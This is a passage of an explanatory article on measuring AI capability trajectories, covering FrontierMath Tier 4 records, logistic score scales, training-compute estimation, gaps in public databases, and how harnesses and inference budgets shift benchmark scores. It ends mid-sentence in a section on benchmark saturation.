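# Tracking AI capabilities and risks across model generations: data, methods and evidence

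## What a capability trajectory is

A capability trajectory is a series of comparable measurements of one ability, such as solving mathematics problems, across successive artificial intelligence (AI) models. The models are ordered by release date, training computation, or generation. People study trajectories to learn how AI abilities change and how fast. The same method can track risks, such as how often models assist with dangerous requests. Most of the measurements come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

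FrontierMath Tier 4 is a convenient first example because its useful life fell within fourteen months. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, released it in July 2025 with 50 exceptionally hard problems by expert mathematicians, according to its reference page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Only the 48 private problems count toward the score. A model may reason at length and run Python code, but must then submit a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero.

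OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model at launch. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market opened the same day, still records its score. Two weeks later, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro then took the record by a single problem, a lead that was not statistically significant according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report later records on the original test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced that test with a corrected one of 43 problems, 41 of them private, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains. The scores on the corrected test come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a third-party copy of Epoch AI's results file.

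| Date | Model with the best score | Solved | Score | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini (high) | 3 of 48 | 6.25% | original | Manifold |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | original | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% | original | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% | original | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% | original | Epoch AI |
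| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 | 39.6% | original | LLM Reference |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | corrected | LLM Reference |

The table follows the frontier, meaning the best measured performance among all models available at a given date. It ends in saturation, where the best models score so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates them. Later in September, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 100%, and with 41 problems, each of those gaps is roughly one problem. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra "saturates" the test.

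Even a series this simple involves choices. Epoch AI also counts the problems that any model has ever solved, which gives a higher curve: 20 problems after GPT-5.4, when the best single model had 18. Google DeepMind claimed 48% for its AI Co-mathematician in 2026, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, found no independent verification, and the table leaves the claim out. (It keeps GPT-5.5 Pro, although the source does not record who ran that test, so the April row is the weakest of the seven.)

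OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, since it funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems. If access had inflated its models' results, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, and Epoch AI found a similar pattern for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. These samples are small, but they provide no evidence that access inflated the results.

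### What a score depends on

It is tempting to read 31% as a property of GPT-5.2 Pro. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts, treats a score as the joint product of a model, a test and a procedure. For a single benchmark, his equation reduces to

$$Y = h_v(\theta_{m,t};\; p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score and $\theta_{m,t}$ is the ability of model $m$ at date $t$. The function $h_v$ represents how version $v$ of the test turns ability into a score. The harness $p$ is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that lets it act. The inference budget $r$ is the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), time, attempts or money that the model may use on a task. The scoring rule is $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Costa offers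 the equation as a way to keep track of these factors and does not fit it to data. He adds that ability may have several dimensions, in which case one number cannot represent it.

Nearly all of these terms have changed since Tier 4 was introduced. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold, to a hard limit of one million, because models were increasingly running out. It then reran only some recent strong models. Epoch AI usually tests through its own harness, but for the January record it typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand after the harness kept timing out. The same month it found a fault in its grader for one problem and gave credit to five model settings that had answered correctly. Network failures can also affect scores. Grok 4's score of 2% in July 2025 includes eight problems out of 48 on which the connection failed, and Epoch AI's procedure generally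 counted those as wrong.

Chance has a larger effect on test results than one might guess. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice in October 2025, once in the web application and once through the usual harness. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two.

In June 2026, the institute reran the same dated version of GPT-5 Pro on the corrected test. LLM Reference lists the result as 19.5% (eight of 41 problems), up from 12.5% (six of 48) in October. The model was the same, so a line joining the two scores would show progress that did not happen. The problems and the grading had changed, the token budget was probably larger, and the difference in scores could also be due to chance.

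### The logistic curve

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, while ability has no obvious limits of that kind. The usual way to connect the two is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that gives the probability of a correct answer:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ the difficulty of the problem, both on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Read backwards, the curve turns a score into log-odds, $\theta - b = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is the form in which analysts often fit trends.

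| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

Each step to the right is the same gain in ability, but the score rises by about 3 points from −4 to −3, 23 points from −1 to 0, and 3 points again from 3 to 4. So if a model family's ability improves at a constant pace, its score on a hard benchmark will barely rise at first, then rise quickly, then level off.

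Equal gains in score can also hide unequal gains in ability. On Tier 4, going from three solved problems to six and going from 15 to 18 both added about 6 points, but the first raised log-odds by 0.76 and the second by 0.28. Near the ceiling, the conversion from score to log-odds becomes unstable. Going from 39 to 40 problems out of 41 adds 0.72, and a perfect score corresponds to infinite ability. Saturation is harmful in practice because one lucky answer or faulty problem can then decide the ability estimate.

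The S-shaped curve is an assumption. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, which makes the curve flatter than the formula for a single difficulty. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor above zero. Guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 27% to 28% in a table by Epoch AI is hardly evidence that it knows any science. Costa notes that the logistic form suits scores with a floor and a ceiling, but that other forms do too. Researchers have also built scales that outlast any one test. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Another is the time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete.

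### Release date, training compute and generation

The questions a capability trajectory can answer depend on its horizontal axis. Release date is the most common choice, and it suits questions about what AI could do by a given time and how long a government or company has to prepare. It cannot explain why capabilities rose, because nearly everything about AI development changed over the same period. Analysts also need a rule for which date to use, because testing can begin before release. The test run for GPT-6 Astra began on August 30, 2026, some days before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers could use the model.

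Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Plotting scores against training compute shows how ability varies with the amount of computation, and whether newer models score higher with the same amount. This requires both the compute and the score for the same models, which can be difficult to get. In Costa's sample, there is no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models (those whose developers do not release them for download).

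A model generation is one of a developer's successive major releases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ordering models by generation, or by the smaller numbered releases within one, shows only what each of a developer's models added to the one before. This comparison holds the company and some of its methods fixed, but the steps vary in size because the developer decides what counts as a new version. OpenAI reported Tier 4 scores of 12.5% for GPT-5.1 and 14.6% for GPT-5.2, a gain of one problem.

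A model can also score lower than its predecessor. A frontier series never shows this because it tracks only the best score so far. On the corrected test, LLM Reference lists Grok 4.6 at 31.7% and its successor, Grok 4.7, at 17.1%. The models solved 13 and seven problems respectively, so chance may explain the drop, but a user who upgraded in September 2026 had no reason to expect Grok 4.7 to match the frontier's progress.

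### Description, comparison, extrapolation, explanation

People use the same curve to support claims of very different strength. A descriptive claim states what testers measured, such as that the best Tier 4 score was 6.25% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. It requires accurate records and a note that the test changed between those dates.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier on the ECI has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Comparing these rates is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Raw percentages don't meet that condition, as the logistic curve shows.

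An extrapolation adds the assumption that whatever produced the past trend will continue. Epoch AI moved partly from description to extrapolation when it wrote in 2025 that growth in capabilities "shows no sign of slowing down". Tier 4 scores give some idea of how well such assumptions hold. At one point in 2025, traders on Manifold put a 50% chance on the year's best score landing between 10% and 20%. The best score did fall in that range, and Gemini 3 Pro's 19% was still the record in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

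Simple extrapolation did worse over the next year. A straight line from the launch score through GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% in April 2026 gives about 54% for early September, and the same line drawn in log-odds gives about 64%. The actual figure was 97.6%. Part of the error probably comes from the test rather than the models, because a faulty problem can deny credit for correct work and the June revision corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. Scores had already risen by then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the corrected version and reported a "significant increase" in mathematical capability, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Neither extrapolation can show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from the changes to the problems.

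A causal explanation, which attributes the rise to a particular change, is the strongest kind of claim. The timing of the ECI figures fits the view that reasoning training sped up progress, but timing alone cannot establish it. Costa writes that the smoothness of a similar curve, which relates training compute to time horizons, does not reveal whether compute, algorithms, data, inference effort, model family or test procedure caused the change. Experiments that vary one ingredient at a time provide better evidence. He points to Pythia, a suite of research models trained on data in a fixed order, with many intermediate versions saved. Public releases by competing companies lack such controls.

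### History: the first public records

Researchers had published scores on shared tests for decades before anyone gathered them systematically across the field. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, started *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an open notebook that collected results from published papers on tasks such as image recognition and game playing. It plotted them by date, alongside human performance where available. Later that year the AI Index, a project that grew out of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, published its first annual report, which covered technical results as well as counts of papers, course enrolments and investment.

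Once there were enough such records, researchers could study the benchmarks themselves. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) assembled data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large share quickly approached saturation, many were never widely used, and gains often came in unforeseen bursts. Tier 4 is a late and rather extreme case of a known pattern.

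Policy researchers now want capability curves for government planning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and fact-checking, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Such a trigger is useful only if somebody regularly measures the capability, and they consider annual assessments too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s. They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and they want public money to support continuous testing outside the companies that build the models.

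Sarma and colleagues mainly ask developers for a record of how much AI research AI systems already do, since the companies can observe this directly and outsiders mostly have to infer it. They expect developers to be reluctant, because a company that was the only one to publish such figures might invite regulation or help its competitors. Developers also use capability series commercially, and the launch announcements for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both advertised Tier 4 scores.

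## The data a trajectory needs

A capability trajectory combines facts about models with facts about tests, and these often come from different organisations. An outside tester knows how it ran a benchmark but rarely knows how much computation went into training the model. The developer knows this but may publish only a score. Anyone building a trajectory must combine both kinds of facts in one record per result, and each missing field rules out some later inference.

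| Field | What to write down | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated identifier, reasoning setting, company hosting the model | A new version or setting passes for a new model |
| Release date | Day of public release, separate from any announcement | Rates per year are wrong, most of all over short periods |
| End of training | Date on which training stopped | Nobody can check whether the model could have seen the test in training, or how long the developer had it before the public did |
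| Training compute | FLOP, method of estimation, error range | Larger training runs look the same as better methods |
| Harness | Software and version, prompts, tools | Gains from better software count as gains in the model |
| Inference budget | Limits on tokens, time, attempts and money | A model that may work longer looks more able |
| Scoring rule | How the grader marks answers, the score from guessing, the treatment of failed runs | Scores do not convert to a common scale |
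| Number of runs | Runs per task and their spread | Chance passes for progress |
| Results per task | The outcome of every run on every task | Nobody can estimate task difficulty or remove faulty tasks |
| Source | Who ran the test, where the result appeared, date of retrieval | Copies of one measurement count as independent confirmation |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format that covers most of the fields about testing. The format leaves unknown settings visibly blank instead of filling in defaults, and it keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses. If a series used the lower score for LLaMA and a score from the other harness for its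 successor, about 15 points of the apparent progress would come from the change of harness.

The choice of harness still affects scores on newer tests. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

Model names can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only the second name identifies a dated version. Even a dated version may not fully identify what was tested. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b through several hosting companies, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach one of them, so the model performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

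The scoring rule can push a score below what guessing would earn. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, because Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Repeated runs also help show whether chance explains a difference between two testers' scores. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI suspects different settings but could not trace the cause, since testers often do not publish their prompts or temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are).

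Most public results have gaps of this kind. Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Developers documented their settings worse than outsiders did: where both had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers none. (The data on test runs come from Batzner and colleagues' repository, and the two projects share many contributors, so they are not independent surveys.)

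### Estimating training compute

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips wait for memory and for each other. OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which that chip peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilisation:

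$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The second method counts operations. For a language model with $N$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ tokens of training data, counting repeats,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ includes only the active ones. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary details, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

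Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, is one of the few well-documented cases where both methods can be used to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Records* reproduces an entry that gives $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP from chip-hours and $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ from parameters and data, a difference of 9%. This agreement suggests the methods are sound, but it is little evidence about models whose developers disclose neither chip-hours nor parameters and data.

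When a model's compute is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's scores. These estimates are useless for studying how compute affects scores, because they are derived from that relationship. Epoch AI marks them so that analysts can filter them out.

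Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to its estimates, each standing for a 90% interval. The errors are wide enough to change a trend. If someone fits ability against the logarithm of compute, random errors in compute flatten the line:

$$\beta_{\text{fitted}} \approx \beta_{\text{true}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the models' true log-compute and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the errors. The last column below assumes that true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and that the errors are independent and normal on the log scale.

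| Epoch AI's label | 90% interval | Share of the true slope that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 92% |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 73% |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 55% |

GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. Real errors are probably not independent, either. A wrong guess about one company's hardware would push the estimates for all its models in the same direction, and more data from that company would not fix this.

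### The public databases

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) is the main public source on how developers built their models. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file daily and lets anyone reuse it with attribution. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's description of the fields, nearly all have a date, 64% have a parameter count, 38% have training compute and 2% have a figure for utilisation. The date may refer to publication, announcement or release. Epoch AI enters the 15th when it knows only the month, and 1 July when it knows only the year. The resulting error of up to six months hardly matters in a series that covers decades, but most records on FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted less than six months.

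Definitions also change. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels have had their current meaning since June 2024. One page of the documentation defines a frontier model as one in the top five by training compute at its release, and another page uses the top ten. A study that uses the frontier label needs to keep a dated copy of the file and state which definition it follows.

Epoch AI keeps benchmark scores separately, in a hub it opened in November 2024 and overhauled in February 2025 (Epoch AI, *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). For tests that Epoch AI runs itself, readers can usually open a log of each question, answer and grade. For scores from elsewhere, Epoch AI gives the source but has less insight into the settings. Its own runs do not include models that companies use only internally.

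The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on this hub. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and for 14 of the benchmarks the index relies on scores that developers reported. Where a model has results under several settings, the index uses the highest, which favors models tested under more settings. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so a new release can be missing until it has enough scores.

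METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to METR's analysis code and raw data, and METR runs each task six times independently. METR updates the series irregularly, with gaps of between a day and about ten weeks from March 2025 to May 2026. It warns against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's horizons are one of the 59 inputs to the ECI, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* confirms that Epoch AI takes them directly from METR, so agreement between the ECI and METR's series is weaker evidence than it appears.

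Stanford HAI's annual AI Index has broader coverage and less detail. The main chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* shows only each year's best model on each benchmark, with scores converted to a percentage of human performance. The chart therefore can't show changes within a year, and the conversion can confuse readers. The report describes 2025 performance on SWE-bench Verified as close to 100%, apparently on the converted scale, but its timeline of releases puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, at about 77%.

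Public leaderboards are the easiest source to collect but among the hardest to interpret. On Arena, users vote between models' answers, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Batzner and colleagues note that such leaderboards provide little information about settings. Singh and colleagues (2025), as reported by Stanford HAI, argue that developers can test or swap variants outside the public record. If a company tests many variants and publishes the best, part of that variant's rating is luck. Arena keeps a historical leaderboard, which at least lets analysts save dated copies, as the AI Index did in March 2026.

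### Costa's audit

Costa tried to forecast capability milestones from records like these but could not link them well enough, so he audited them instead. He stopped adding evidence on 12 August 2026, when he had 62 systems and 144 dated events, including releases, benchmark results and corrections. He then checked which systems, closed or open-weight (downloadable by anyone), had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

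| | Both | Compute only | Horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| All | 7 | 36 | 19 | 62 |

Only seven systems have both a compute value and a horizon, although each field looks reasonably complete on its own (43 systems have compute and 26 have a horizon). The seven also cluster in time, and no closed release from 2026 in the sample has a compute value.

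The zero for open-weight systems applies only to METR's current test, Time Horizon 1.1, because Costa used no other. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) covers an open-weight Chinese model on 76 tasks, and METR's log of updates lists horizons for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from before the current version. In *louismegatron's Shortform*, a forum user found Chinese models in the older data and none in the new. An analyst using the older scale could probably find more than seven pairs.

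Costa also measured how far the evidence depends on a few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative events (73.2%), and by his calculation the record is as concentrated as if 1.85 equally large sources had produced it. The 52 events appear to be two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems. Both horizons come from the same runs, so it would be reasonable to count each pair as one event, which would lower METR's share to 26 of 45 (58%). Even then, one mistake by METR could affect most of the record, and METR had to correct an error in its statistical analysis in March 2026.

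The audit is a preprint by a single author, Costa, who chose systems partly for the compute analysis he had planned. He lists four known systems that are missing from the sample. METR therefore dominates partly because he looked for METR horizons. Reuel and colleagues' collection is much larger and is better evidence that independent replication is rare.

### Why the gaps distort trends

Whether a model has a compute figure depends on who built it, when, and whether the public can download it, so dropping models without one can shift a trend as well as make it less precise. Disclosure is also getting worse. According to Stanford HAI, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on compute.

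For example, suppose closed models improve steadily and open-weight models follow the same path seven months behind, which was roughly METR's estimate of the lag in March 2025. An analyst keeps only models with known compute. The best of these is a closed model at the start of a two-year window and an open-weight model at the end. The series then covers 17 months of progress in 24 months, so the measured rate is 29% below the true rate.

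A fixed correction would not solve this, because the lag changes. On Arena, the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to more than 3% in March 2026. In a plot of ability against compute, even the direction of the bias is unclear, because nearly all the recent points would be open-weight models, whose developers may get more or less ability from the same compute than closed developers do.

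### Averages, withdrawn models and unreleased models

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model can do. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that succeeded half the time on every task would have about the same average, but users would find it much harder to know when to trust it.

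Per-task results also make comparisons more sensitive. When METR moved to new testing software, o3's time horizon on the same tasks went from 94 minutes to 78, with error ranges that overlapped almost completely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a task-by-task comparison still showed o3 doing significantly better with the old software. Per-task results also let researchers drop faulty questions and recalculate the scores. With only averages, they can at best rescale for a known error rate.

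Testers have good reason to withhold full transcripts, since published questions may end up in training data. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes logs for only ten public problems. A table of successes and failures, listed by anonymous task number, would avoid most of that risk and still allow most of the analysis.

Once a model is withdrawn, researchers can no longer collect data they are missing on it. METR had estimated time horizons for 33 models on its first set of tasks but re-estimated only 14 on the second. It did not re-estimate the others because some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR used its old software to run the new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 before their developer retired them. It reused its old horizon estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

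Retesting old models can change estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. On METR's new tasks, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates did not use identical sets of models. If both GPT-4 versions had no longer been available, METR would have had to combine new scores for recent models with old scores for early ones. Open-weight models are less exposed to this problem because anyone who has saved a copy can test it again.

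Unreleased models are missing from the recent end of the series. METR evaluates some models before release but publishes a horizon only once the model is public, so the public frontier trails what developers have internally. A constant delay would shift the curve to later dates without changing its slope. A growing delay would flatten the curve even if internal progress continued at the same pace, and a shrinking delay would steepen it. Comparing the date each model finished training with its release date would reveal such a change, but Epoch AI's models database has no field for the end of training.

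## Keeping scores comparable when tests change

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model received two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. Scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results, which differ because of the harness.

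ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal interface in its Standard harness. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

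| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

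The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this can happen, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra now support the claim. The effect probably extends to other companies' models. With a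 harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

News coverage, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, a gain of 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points. Comparing both with the adapter would require Sol's adapter score. If the adapter roughly tripled Sol's 7.8%, as OpenAI's settings did on the public games, the gain would be about 77 points.

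The Standard harness is the safer default for tracking progress over time because it treats every developer's models alike. But it removes the models' earlier reasoning, which puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because they are trained to work with that reasoning still available. The disadvantage could grow if later models depend on it more. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, so analysts can follow either series without mixing the two.

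Published scores can also change after release. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found changes to five metrics. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

### How the inference budget changes scores

Even on a single harness, a score depends on how long the model may work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model did five runs of every task in which it was told whether each submitted answer was right, and five in which it was not. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens, repeated itself or, when given feedback, succeeded.

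| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
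| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench shows that a small usual budget does not always limit models' performance.

The budget's effect on a trend depends on whether newer models make better use of a larger one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. A small fixed budget would therefore understate the difference between generations, and raising the budget only for new models would overstate it. Epoch AI's tenfold increase on FrontierMath Tier 4 carries some of that second risk, because Epoch AI reran only some of the earlier models.

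Equal token budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison, because it also matters how a model spends its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten independent attempts and counted a success if any attempt was right. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse than with one long attempt. (Counting any correct attempt is generous, since a user without an answer key may not know which answer to trust.)

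Budgets can also change which model ranks higher. In *DeepStress* (2026), a test of systems that search for information, rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 tool calls, because tighter limits penalised systems that search a lot before answering. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that a longer budget lowered a small Qwen model's average score but raised a large one's. Part of the small model's drop was an artefact, because only completed runs received scores and the longer budget may have let weaker runs finish. Among configurations with at least three completed runs at every budget, the small model scored 0.81 with the short budget and 0.82 with the long one.

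Analysts often can't correct for any of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of published results and found that 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no cost limit.

### Fixed budget, matched cost or best elicitation

Testers have three main options. They can give every model the same budget, spend the same amount of money on each, or aim for best elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test.

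A fixed budget is best for measuring how much better one model is than another under the same conditions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range and publishing the whole curve of score against tokens. The main drawback is that generating a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one.

Comparing systems at matched cost shows a buyer what a given sum will achieve. *DeltaSelect* (2026) cites an earlier argument by Kapoor and colleagues that costs should be controlled because repeated sampling can make one agent design look better than another. Matching cost makes a large difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where a $20,000 limit would exclude all its Standard runs but include the adapter run that scored 99.9%. The relevant cost is that of running the chosen system, which *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) separates from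 the cost of testing the candidates. Developers can change their prices at any time, so a series at matched cost can rise without any change in the models. Recording tokens as well as dollars makes it possible to separate price changes from changes in the models.

Best elicitation is the right way to estimate what a determined, well-funded user could do with a model, which is often what matters for dangerous capabilities. The result is still only a lower bound, since someone else may find a better harness. The scores also make a poor trend line by themselves, because they rise when testers get better at elicitation as well as when models improve. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed protocol for the main series and plot the best elicited scores separately.

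### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Even a test run under constant conditions eventually stops separating the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this in 60 text-based benchmarks, comparing the highest score on each, $s_1$, with the fifth highest, $s_5$. Their saturation index is

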